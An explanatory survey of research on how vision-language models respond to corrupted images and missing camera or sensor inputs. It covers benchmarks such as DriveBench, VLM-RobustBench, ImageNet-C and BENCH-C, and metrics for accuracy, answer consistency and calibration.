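# How multimodal models behave when images are corrupted or sensors are missing

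## What are corrupted and missing inputs, and what does inconsistency mean?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. Researchers have also proposed them for driving, robotics and medicine, where images often arrive in poor condition. Image corruption means non-adversarial damage, such as that caused by fog, mud on a lens, a loose cable or an interrupted upload. In the extreme case, no usable image arrives. A VLM may still reply fluently, and the reply may give no sign that anything went wrong.

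### How a picture becomes an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each one, which is a list of numbers that represents what the patch looks like in its surroundings. A small connecting network converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the question.

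*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, uses a single trained matrix to convert image features into a sequence of vectors, each the same length as the language model's word vectors. If X is the image, g the encoder and W the matrix, the features are Z = g(X) and the converted vectors are H = WZ. Later designs are more elaborate. In Qwen3-VL, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a two-layer network compresses each 2×2 block of features into one visual token (a token is the unit a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word in text). Extra connections carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

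After the conversion, the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the vector of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, computing each from all the image and text tokens before it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists caps of 70 to 1,120 visual tokens per image, so a photograph can take up as much of the context as a few sentences or a couple of pages. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model has no separate encoder and instead uses one large matrix multiplication to project raw patches of 48×48 pixels directly into the language model's space.

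No step in this chain has to check whether the picture is usable. An encoder computes vectors for a black rectangle just as it does for a street, and the language model computes a next token from whatever vectors it receives. The language model's fluency comes largely from text. When Qwen Team began connecting the encoder and language model of Qwen3-VL, they trained only the network between them, which means the language model could already write a plausible sentence about traffic before it received any pictures. A VLM can learn to reply that the image is black, but that response has to come from training rather than from the architecture.

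In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models of that generation questions about images, across 20 categories, without supplying any image. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With instructions typical of evaluations added, most models did so in 90–100% of cases. A failed upload has the same effect, since the user's question still refers to a picture. Models can also invent details when given a black image. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model given only black pixels cited "visual evidence" that a man was indoors washing dishes.

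### Kinds of damage

Driving provides useful examples because a car's cameras encounter nearly every kind of problem. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark that tests twelve VLMs of the GPT-4o generation on questions about street scenes. It includes fifteen simulated corruptions in five groups.

| Group | Corruptions | One example, and how the software produces it |
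|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | Brightness, dark, snow, fog, rain | Fog: blends a layer of fractal noise over the picture |
| Objects on the lens | Water splash, lens obstacle | Lens obstacle: blurs part of the picture through a randomly placed elliptical mask |
| Sensor failure | Camera crash, frame lost, saturation | Camera crash: replaces the frames of the affected camera with black ones |
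| Motion blur | Motion blur, zoom blur | Motion blur: smears the picture along a line |
| Transmission error | Bit error, colour quantisation, H.265 compression | Bit error: adds random bit-level noise to the image data |

Simulation lets a researcher ask the same question about the same scene with and without the damage, so that nothing else differs. However, simulated damage only approximates real damage. Simulated fog, for example, can be a layer of noise over a flat photograph, and a model's score on such images is evidence about real fog only to the extent that the noise resembles it.

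Researchers apply most corruptions at several strengths, or severities, often on a scale of one to five. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses a much longer list of 49 corruptions, including rotation, stretching, resampling and watermarks. Forty-two of them come in three severities and seven are either on or off, which makes 133 conditions. Severity is a software setting, and Saxena and colleagues found it a weak guide to how hard a picture is for a model. These are all natural corruptions, produced by weather, optics and electronics, unlike adversarial attacks, in which someone designs a disturbance to make the model fail.

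The extent of the loss matters as much as its cause. Fog or blur usually leaves some of the evidence in place, such as the outline of a lorry or the colour of a traffic light. When one of several cameras fails, the model loses everything in that camera's view but keeps the other views intact. DriveBench's prompt provides for up to six pictures, from cameras at the front, the back and the four corners of the car. If the rear camera fails, the model loses all the visual evidence for a question about the car behind, but it can still answer one about the junction ahead. Where a question concerned only one camera, Xie and colleagues supplied only that camera's picture. Replacing it with a black frame would therefore leave the model with no visual information, whereas a real car would still have five working cameras.

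Many vehicles also carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. A sensor input is missing when a system completely loses a camera, a LiDAR or any other sensor it normally uses. What the system can still do depends on whether another sensor covers the same part of the scene.

### Three ways to take the picture away

Researchers test how much a model's answers depend on the image by removing or obscuring it, and the result varies with the method they use.

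One method replaces the picture with black pixels. The encoder still runs and the language model still receives its full set of visual tokens, so it can report that the image is black. A second method supplies no image, as in a failed upload. The context then contains only text, which may well still refer to "the image". A third keeps the positions for the visual tokens but fills them with zeros. An encoder would hardly ever produce all-zero features from a real photograph, or even from a black image, so the language model receives input unlike anything in its training and its response is hard to predict.

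Two of these methods gave very different results on DriveLM-Agent, a VLM fine-tuned on driving questions. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby road users were moving, Xie and colleagues measured 95.56% accuracy with clean pictures, 64.91% with black pixels and 90.72% with zeroed features. A reader could conclude from the zeroed features alone that the picture barely matters, or from the black pixels alone that it matters a good deal. The correct answer to most of these questions was "going ahead", and the model tended to default to it in both conditions, though apparently less often with black pixels. On questions about the car's own behaviour, accuracy was lower but followed the same order, at 58.82% with clean pictures, 28.16% with black pixels and 35.91% with zeroed features.

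Leaving the image out can differ just as sharply from blanking it. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) had VLMs steer a simulated car by choosing among five actions: stop, slow, straight, left and right. When they replaced the road image with a uniform grey rectangle, the small model SmolVLM chose the same action as it had with the road image on 90.3% of frames. When they supplied no image, it did so on only 9.7%. That model's choices depended far more on whether it received a picture than on what the picture showed. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose "stop" on all 144 frames whether it received a grey picture, random noise or no picture.

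The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Asadi and colleagues found that models scored worse when they were told the image was missing and asked to guess than when they were given the same questions with no mention that the image was missing.

Papers sometimes use the same label for different inputs. In DriveBench, "text-only" means that the model received fully black images, a condition that one of its tables labels "no image". In the study by de Curtò and colleagues, "text-only" means that the model received no image. Two "text-only" scores are therefore comparable only if both tests withheld the image in the same way.

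### One question, three pictures

A typical DriveBench question gives an object's position in a camera picture and asks for the object's moving status, with the options "going ahead", "turn left" and "turn right". Suppose the object is a car going ahead, and a tester asks each of three invented models the question three times, once with a clean picture, once with a foggy one in which the car's direction is still visible, and once with a black one.

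| | Clean | Foggy | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Going ahead | Going ahead | Going ahead |
| Model B | Going ahead | Turn left | Going ahead |
| Model C | Going ahead | Going ahead | "The image is black; I cannot tell" |

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Model A scores three out of three. Models B and C score two out of three under ordinary marking, which gives no credit for admitting that the picture is black. Yet C is the model one would want in a car, because it keeps its answer while the evidence remains and says when the evidence is gone. Accuracy alone ranks A above C because A gave the correct answer for the black picture, which can only have been a guess.

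Answer consistency is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer under two input conditions, whether or not that answer is correct. A and C give the same answer for the clean and foggy pictures. B changes its answer, which is a fault because the car was still visible in the fog. A and B also give the same answer for the clean and black pictures, which is worrying because the black picture shows nothing. Whether inconsistency is good or bad therefore depends on how much evidence the second picture still held.

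Some models also change their answers when the image stays the same. De Curtò and colleagues measured this by sending each frame twice, and Kimi-K3 repeated its answer on only 21% of the frames. They attribute the randomness partly to the settings they had to use to run the model. Without the repeat test, they would have mistaken the changes in its answers for a response to the images.

Visual grounding is the dependence of an answer on what the image shows, as opposed to the question's wording or general knowledge. A single answer can't establish it. Model A's reply to the clean picture might come from the car's position on the road or from the fact that most cars go ahead most of the time. A tester has to change the picture and see whether the answers change with it. Saxena and colleagues remove the image and subtract the model's resulting accuracy from its accuracy with clean images, calling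 the difference visual gain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain was 48.2 percentage points on MMBench, which relies heavily on perception, and 11.4 on MMMU-Pro, which relies on reasoning and expert knowledge. Grounding therefore depends on both the model and the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) provides the strongest contrast to models that guess well without the image. On questions written so that only the picture could settle them, open models had negligible accuracy without it.

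Even a large visual gain would not prove that a model uses the right details. In the steering test, MiniCPM-V-4.5 chose "slow" on 142 of 144 real road frames and "stop" on every blank frame, so it reliably distinguished the two, but its choices hardly depended on what was on the road. De Curtò and colleagues therefore also mirrored the frames, swapping left and right. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's choices did track the distance to the vehicle ahead, but it had chosen "left" on 50 of the original frames and never switched to "right" on their mirrored versions.

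Finally, Model C abstains when given the black picture, meaning that it declines to answer or states that the image does not permit an answer. Real models can produce such replies. Xie and colleagues quote one stating that "it is not possible to accurately determine" an object's moving status, but the prompt had mentioned the camera crash. A controller with a fixed set of actions cannot abstain in words. Its closest option is "stop", which may well be the safest choice for a blinded car. But the controller also outputs "stop" when the car ahead is five metres away, so the two cases look the same in a log that records only the command.

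There is no agreed point between a clean image and a black one at which a model should abandon its answer. Human performance offers a rough guide. Xie and colleagues had people answer a sample of the same questions, and their accuracy fell markedly on the corrupted images. This suggests that some of those images were too degraded for people to use, so robust visual perception doesn't explain why a model's answer to them would stay the same.

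## How far does accuracy fall when an image is corrupted?

The open VLMs tested in early 2026 lost only a few percentage points of accuracy under most simulated corruptions, but they lost 25 points or more under a few. How serious a loss looks depends partly on the metric, and the usual metrics come from an older test of image classifiers, which only have to name the object in a photograph.

### The ImageNet-C yardstick

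*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by corrupting the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of pictures labelled by object. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied fifteen corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather, and digital damage such as JPEG compression) at five severities each, giving 75 damaged versions of every photograph. They asked researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because they wanted to measure how well a network handles kinds of damage absent from its training data.

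Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two aren't comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E₁ to E₅ are a classifier's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

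The average over all fifteen corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose a new classifier has an error rate of 20% on clean photographs and 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% at five levels of fog, while AlexNet has 45% on clean photographs and 60, 68, 75, 82 and 90% in fog. The fog error rates add up to 300 for the new classifier and 375 for AlexNet, so the new classifier's corruption error is 300/375, or 80%. Across the five levels, fog adds a total of 200 points to the new classifier's clean error rate and 150 to AlexNet's. The ratio of these increases, which Hendrycks and Dietterich call relative corruption error, is 133%. The new classifier makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet does, but its accuracy falls more from its clean level.

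*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* found that relative robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100%, but its error rate on clean images was also much lower than AlexNet's, at 23.9% against 43.5%.

A model can score well above zero on multiple-choice questions by guessing. *ChEF* (2023), an early evaluation of VLMs, reported that corruption caused only modest drops in accuracy but large drops in the part of accuracy above random guessing. It put the guessing score on MMBench at 27.57%, so a model that fell from 60% to 52% on MMBench would lose about a quarter of what it had scored above chance.

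### Small average losses and a few very large ones

Saxena and colleagues used VLM-RobustBench, the list of 49 corruptions described earlier, to test current open models: Qwen3-VL with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, InternVL3.5 with 4, 8 and 14 billion, Molmo2 with 4 and 8 billion, and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. They also tested two Qwen3-VL models that reason at length before answering, and reported their results separately. Each model answered 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro with clean images, with no image and under all 133 corrupted conditions.

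The nine main models scored between 85.3% and 90.7% on clean MMBench images. Their published figures imply average drops of about 0.7 points at low corruption severity, 1.9 at medium and 4.6 at high. On MMMU-Pro, where clean accuracy was only 31.2% to 42.0%, the corresponding drops were about 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 points. These drops are net, because some wrong answers become right when the image changes. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the BENCH-C testbed to examine reliability failures that such totals don't show.

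The worst conditions were far worse than the average. The table gives the drop in MMBench accuracy, in percentage points, at high severity.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.6 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic warping | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
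| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

JPEG compression at the same setting cost Qwen3-VL 0.3 points and InternVL3.5 0.6.

Upsampling was the worst condition on MMBench for every model, with drops from 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B to 33.9 for Molmo2-8B. It is also the hardest result to interpret, because upsampling enlarges a picture, here by a factor of up to six, and fills in the new pixels by interpolation, which needn't remove any of the original detail. Saxena and colleagues give the scale factors but say little else about the procedure, so the loss could come from the interpolation, the model's own resizing of a very large picture, or some step between the two.

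Turning a picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on average, and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1, both larger drops than most corruptions caused at high severity. These numbers probably overstate how badly the models fail. Inverting the colours changes the correct answer to a question about colour, and a flip can change the correct answer to a question about position, so a model that describes the altered picture accurately may be marked wrong.

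Saxena and colleagues also expressed each drop as a share of visual gain, the accuracy a model gains from having the image. On MMBench, high-severity upsampling removed 65.6% of this gain. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from clean images and lost 7.4 under the same corruption, so it did slightly worse with the damaged image than with none. That difference is only one or two questions, but the significance of a seven-point drop depends on how much the image helps on that benchmark.

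Mean corruption error (mCE) can add little information beyond accuracy on clean images. In a version that uses Gemma 3 instead of AlexNet as the baseline, Qwen3-VL-30B had the best (lowest) mCE on MMBench, at 62.9%, but its error rate on clean images was already 63% of Gemma's.

### Severity settings are a poor guide

At low severity, glass blur lowered the nine models' accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points, more than most other corruptions did at high severity. However, the researchers chose the settings for each corruption separately, so "low" glass blur is not necessarily milder than "high" JPEG compression, except in how it looks to a person.

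Qwen3-VL lost less accuracy to glass blur as the severity rose, with the loss shrinking from 7.0 points to 5.6 and then 4.1. Glass blur normally scatters neighbouring pixels as well as smoothing them. In the published settings, only the smoothing increases with severity, so the stronger versions may blend the scattered pixels into something closer to an ordinary soft photograph. This could explain the smaller losses, but Saxena and colleagues did not test it.

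Across all models and graded corruptions, accuracy did not fall steadily as severity rose from low to high in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The average rank correlation between severity and accuracy loss, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

They argue that sampling variance can't explain these reversals because they fixed the random seeds. That seems too strong. Fixed seeds make a run repeatable, but the questions are still a sample, and one MMBench question moves accuracy by 0.12 points. When a corruption is nearly harmless at every setting, two or three questions can reverse the order. The glass blur reversal is harder to dismiss because it appears in the nine-model average on both benchmarks.

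### Model families differ more than model sizes

Shot noise reduced accuracy more than twice as much for Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 as for Qwen3-VL. Model size doesn't explain the gap. Saxena and colleagues counted a severe failure whenever a model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy on clean images. On MMBench, the 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL each failed severely in 3.8% of conditions, compared with 9.0% for InternVL3.5-14B.

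Within model families, larger models lost slightly less accuracy on MMBench. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an average drop 0.4 to 1.4 points smaller, although each estimate rests on only two or three models. On MMMU-Pro, the larger Qwen3-VL models lost more, but they also had more accuracy to lose, since the 30-billion-parameter model gained 17.0 points from clean images.

It's unclear which feature of a model family is responsible, because families differ in encoder, training data and image resizing all at once, and Gemma 3 is a single model. The encoder is a plausible candidate. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Tu and colleagues of 84 versions of CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. In that study, the encoder's architecture strongly affected its sensitivity to blur.

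Some apparent robustness may only reflect a bias toward one answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives an example in which models are asked whether a synthetic scene contains a grey sphere. Qwen3-VL-8B switched to "No" even under mild noise, while Llama-3.2-11B kept answering "Yes" at every noise level. A model that defaults to "Yes" would look robust on any question where yes is correct.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to make it more robust. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning models built on the same architectures, using 20 corruptions and eight benchmarks. On average, Qwen3-VL-8B kept 87.8% of its accuracy on clean images, and its reasoning version kept 85.6%. When both models in a pair answered a question correctly with the clean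 image, 91.1% of the time they either both stayed correct or both failed with the corrupted one. This makes sense if the limit is what the encoder captures, since more reasoning can't recover a number that the corruption has erased.

### Fine detail goes first

The same study shows how much the task matters. These are accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Subject of the questions | Clean | Corrupted |
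|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Charts | 79.9 | 54.0 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 92.3 | 76.1 |
| InfoVQA | Infographics | 83.0 | 70.3 |
| MMStar | General reasoning about images | 64.1 | 57.9 |
| MathVision | Mathematics with figures | 63.5 | 61.8 |
| MMMU | University-level subjects | 56.6 | 55.4 |

Accuracy fell most on charts and written text. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 26 points on ChartQA. Its reasoning version started higher, at 86.6%, but fell to almost the same accuracy, 54.3%. One of the 20 corruptions was a blank image, which lowers every average. If Qwen3-VL-8B got no ChartQA questions right without a picture, that condition would account for about four of the 26 points. The remaining 22 are still far more than the loss on MMMU, where a blurred diagram may matter less because the question and the model's general knowledge supply much of the answer.

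Blur is often the most harmful of the common corruptions. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), a version of LLaVA tested at severity 3 of 5 scored lowest with blur on all five benchmarks listed. On MMBench, it scored 55.3% with blur, 60.9% with noise, 62.0% with weather effects and 63.4% with digital damage. The ranking can change with the strength of each corruption and the task. When Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, tested the related model LLaVA-NEXT on naming objects, Gaussian noise reduced accuracy more than blur did. Accuracy was 94.1% on clean photographs, 83.0% under Gaussian noise, 86.8% under defocus blur and 90.5% under motion blur.

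Blur removes fine detail, including surface texture, and Chandhok and colleagues found direct evidence that VLMs rely on texture. When they replaced photographs with edge drawings, which keep an object's outline but remove its texture and colour, LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 52.4%. When they instead cut the photographs into a four-by-four grid and shuffled the tiles, which breaks up the outline but keeps the texture within each tile, accuracy fell only to 65.2%.

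Saxena and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that elastic warping and glass blur do so much harm because they disturb the encoder's image patches, leaving patterns unlike those it learned in training. The tile experiment suggests that moving large pieces of an image around does little harm when the task is to name an object. If the hypothesis is right, the damage probably comes from finer distortion, or it affects questions about position and shape more than questions about identity.

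Corruption can also make a model represent different images more similarly. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* describes work by Bao and colleagues on CLIP, in which the vectors for different images moved closer together as severity increased, both within and between categories. A language model that receives such vectors has less information for telling a dog from a cat.

### When the features get worse but the answers don't

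Some models lose visual information without giving worse answers. To find where the loss occurs, Chandhok and colleagues examined the encoder's output, the output of the network connecting the encoder to the language model, and the final answer. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each network's output to identify the object from the vectors alone. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain enough information to identify the object, whether or not the language model uses it. As a check, they also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and those probes scored only about 10%.

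They then corrupted photographs from Pascal VOC, an object-recognition dataset, with snow, two kinds of blur and four kinds of noise. The table shows accuracy before and after corruption, in per cent.

| Model | Encoder probe | Connecting-network probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 38.0 → 38.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
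| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 |

Corruption didn't make BLIP-2's written answers worse, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because much of the information the probe could detect never reached the answers even when the images were clean. Out of 100 clean photographs, the probe could identify the object in 98, while the model named it correctly in 38. Corruption made about three objects unidentifiable to the probe. The model was probably already getting most of those three wrong, so losing them made little difference to its score. LLaVA-NEXT used its features much better, and its answers lost 6.8 points of accuracy, nearly as much as the 7.6 points its encoder lost.

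These models are old by 2026 standards, and a newer comparison gives mixed results. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) compared probes of Qwen2.5-VL's features with the model's multiple-choice answers on three sets of closely related categories. Under the strongest blur, probe accuracy fell by 15.2, 7.0 and 23.6 points, while answer accuracy fell by 9.8, 14.0 and 13.9. Probe accuracy fell more on two sets, and answer accuracy fell more on the other. The sizes aren't strictly comparable, because choosing from a few options can be easier than choosing from every category in a dataset. Still, the second set shows that a modest loss in probe accuracy can accompany a much larger loss in answer accuracy.

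### Newer models and more realistic damage

The strongest models of 2026 are mostly missing from these tests. In VLM-RobustBench, only Molmo2 has a technical paper from 2026, and the other families date from 2025. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tests Gemini-3-Flash, a more capable commercial model from the end of 2025, on working out how to operate appliances from pictures. Heavy compression lowered its success rate only from 55.04% to 51.12%, but strong blur lowered it to 38.53%, so its greater capability evidently didn't remove the sensitivity to blur.

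*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) extends corruption testing to GLM-5.3, an open model from 2026, using a trained network to pass images to its frozen language model. It uses MMMU-Pro, where the models in VLM-RobustBench gained an average of only 11.9 points from having the image. A small drop there could mean that GLM-5.3 handles corrupted images well or that it makes little use of images. The study includes a matched test with no image, which is needed to distinguish these explanations.

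Other benchmarks cover more tasks and degrade images more realistically. R-Bench (Li and colleagues, 2024) tests models on multiple-choice questions, open questions and image captioning at three levels of degradation. *Robust-U1* (2026) uses R-Bench and describes a case in which degradation led Qwen2.5-VL to misjudge which way a vehicle was facing. *SpaceDG* (2026) simulates nine kinds of degradation within a 3D reconstruction of a scene, so the effects can follow the scene's geometry. Degradation substantially impaired both open and commercial models on its 1,102 spatial reasoning questions.

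Nearly every accuracy drop in this literature was measured on simulated damage, because real photographs of poor quality seldom come with a clean copy of the same scene. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 543 photographs taken in real low light, but had to leave them out of its comparison of each damaged picture with its clean original.

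## Do the answers stay the same when accuracy does?

A model's accuracy can barely move while many of its individual answers change, because the right answers it loses and the ones it gains cancel out in the total. Let A be its accuracy on clean images, r the share of all questions whose answers go from right to wrong on corrupted images, and w the share whose answers go from wrong to right. Accuracy on the corrupted images is then

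A′ = A − r + w.

Accuracy doesn't change when a model switches from one wrong option to another. If m is the share of questions where this happens, answer consistency is 1 − r − w − m.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right with clean images.

| | Right when corrupted | Wrong when corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 510 | 90 |
| Wrong when clean | 80 | 320, including 60 with a different wrong answer |

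Of 1,000 answers, 90 go from right to wrong, 80 go from wrong to right, and 60 go from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls only from 60% to 59%, but 23% of the answers change. A model with 60% accuracy in both conditions could have as few as 200 questions right in both, if it lost 400 right answers and gained 400 others.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this cancelling in compressed language models. Accuracy stayed about the same because similar proportions of answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. They called these changes flips and didn't count changes between wrong answers, so the invented model flips on 17% of questions. Flips don't always cancel. When Saxena and colleagues split their accuracy drops into right answers lost and gained, the Molmo2 models lost about four on MMBench for each one they gained.

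Some answers also flip for reasons unrelated to the change being tested, as when Kimi-K3 gave different answers to identical frames. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, reports that Blagojevich and Sunderland accounted for this in compressed models by counting only the flips beyond the number caused by restarting the model, switching the software that runs it or grouping the questions differently.

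### BENCH-C: questions whose answers tend to change

In *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that most benchmark questions are poor tests of robustness because models give the same answers even when the image is corrupted. They built BENCH-C from questions where corruption does change the answers, and later revised the paper and retitled it *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*.

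They started with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks, covering charts and documents, spatial puzzles, street scenes and general reasoning. They applied 19 corruptions at five severities and had three small VLMs answer the results. For each model and corruption, they took the five answers, one per severity, and computed

G = (1 − Σπₖ²) / (1 − 1/K),

where K is the number of options and πₖ is the share of the five answers that chose option k. Five identical answers give 0. With four options, three answers of A and two of B give (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/0.75, or 0.64. The average of G over the three models and all corruptions is the question's "discriminative power".

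Sui and colleagues removed every question that scored zero. They ranked the others by discriminative power, plus a bonus for differing from those already chosen, and kept the ones above the mean. That left 849 questions and 80,655 corrupted images. They also gave the most changeable questions the most weight when averaging results over the benchmark.

This selection makes differences between models easier to see, but it prevents BENCH-C from showing how often answers change on ordinary images. If a model changed 20% of its answers on the 849 selected questions and none on the rest of the pool, its overall rate would be only about 4%. The true rate for the pool would probably be somewhat higher, since another model could have trouble with questions that the three small models handled well.

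The main test covered 13 open VLMs from 2024 and 2025. All lost accuracy, with drops ranging from 4.0 percentage points for Falcon2-VLM to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows six of them, with the paper's own robustness score (higher is better) in the last column.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Change when corrupted (points) | Robustness Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2 | −4.1 | −0.059 |
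| Gemma 3 12B | 42.8 | −6.1 | −0.077 |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1 | −4.0 | −0.067 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5 | −4.9 | −0.059 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 59.4 | −8.9 | −0.093 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 | −11.5 | −0.129 |

More accurate models tended to lose more accuracy when images were corrupted. Sui and colleagues suggest that these models rely on fine visual detail, which blur destroys, while weaker ones use coarser features that survive. A simpler explanation is that the weaker models started closer to chance, so they had less accuracy to lose. If guessing gave 25% accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL would have lost 28% of its accuracy above chance and Emu3-Chat 40%, which reverses the order of their losses. Qwen2.5-VL also remained the most accurate of the 13 models on corrupted images.

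### The probabilities behind an answer

A VLM assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question and picks the most probable one. Those probabilities can change a lot without changing the answer. The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) measures this with two quantities.

Uncertainty, S, is the entropy of the option probabilities divided by its maximum:

S = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K.

It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has an equal share. Calibration error, C, is the distance between the model's confidence (its highest option probability) and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). At 90% confidence, a right answer has an error of 0.1 and a wrong answer has an error of 0.9.

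If ΔS and ΔC are the changes from the clean image to the corrupted one, the score in the 2025 paper is

RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊,

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a fall in calibration error. The second is an extra penalty for overconfidence, when the model becomes more certain as its error grows. The third is a penalty for hesitation, when the model becomes less certain although its error shrinks.

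In three invented cases with four options each, the probabilities are 90, 4, 3 and 3%; 55, 25, 10 and 10%; and 96, 2, 1 and 1%. Confidence is the highest probability in each case.

| Clean answer | Corrupted answer | ΔS | ΔC | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | Right, 55% confident | +0.51 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Right, 90% confident | Wrong, 96% confident | −0.16 | +0.86 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | Wrong, 55% confident | +0.51 | −0.35 | +0.17 |

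Accuracy does not change in the first and third cases. In the first, the score falls because the right answer has become fragile. The third is more debatable, because users would want a model to lose confidence in a wrong answer when the picture gets worse, yet the hesitation penalty halves its reward.

In a test with heavy snow, Sui and colleagues grouped mPLUG-Owl3's unchanged answers by how uncertainty and calibration error had shifted. The groups' scores ranged from −0.128 to +0.071, so even unchanged answers had quite different support.

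For ranking models, though, the score adds less to the change in accuracy than its formula suggests. Eight of the 13 models hold the same rank on both measures, none moves more than two places, and the rank correlation is about 0.96, although Sui and colleagues call the score "not highly consistent" with the change in accuracy. The rankings are similar partly because calibration error, as defined here, depends on whether each answer is correct, so it rises whenever right answers become wrong. A model that is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but its average C under this definition is 0.48.

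They also report that the score is more sensitive than accuracy to a one-step increase in severity. This is almost inevitable, because probabilities shift with nearly every change to a picture, whereas accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong.

Commercial models often don't provide their option probabilities, so the revised paper estimates them by asking the same question repeatedly with some randomness switched on and counting how often each answer appears. On 100 questions, GPT-4o lost 7.6 points from a clean accuracy of 68.0%, and Qwen3-VL-Plus lost 8.4 points from 67.9%. Both losses are within the range of the 13 open models, although 100 questions is a small sample.

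### Lost answers and corrected ones

Sui and colleagues calculated the score separately for questions a model had answered correctly with the clean image and those it had answered incorrectly. They call performance on the first group destructive robustness, because corruption can only make those answers worse, and performance on the second corrective robustness.

On questions they originally answered correctly, most models had negative scores under most corruptions, especially blur. On questions they originally got wrong, scores were mostly near zero or slightly negative, so corrupting the image generally didn't fix existing mistakes. Idefics3 was an exception, with positive scores across corruptions on the questions it had got wrong and some of the weaker scores on those it had got right. Sui and colleagues conclude that its answers are unstable and that corruption occasionally pushes one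 in the right direction. The way they divided the questions supports this reading, because randomly changing a wrong answer can only leave accuracy the same or raise it.

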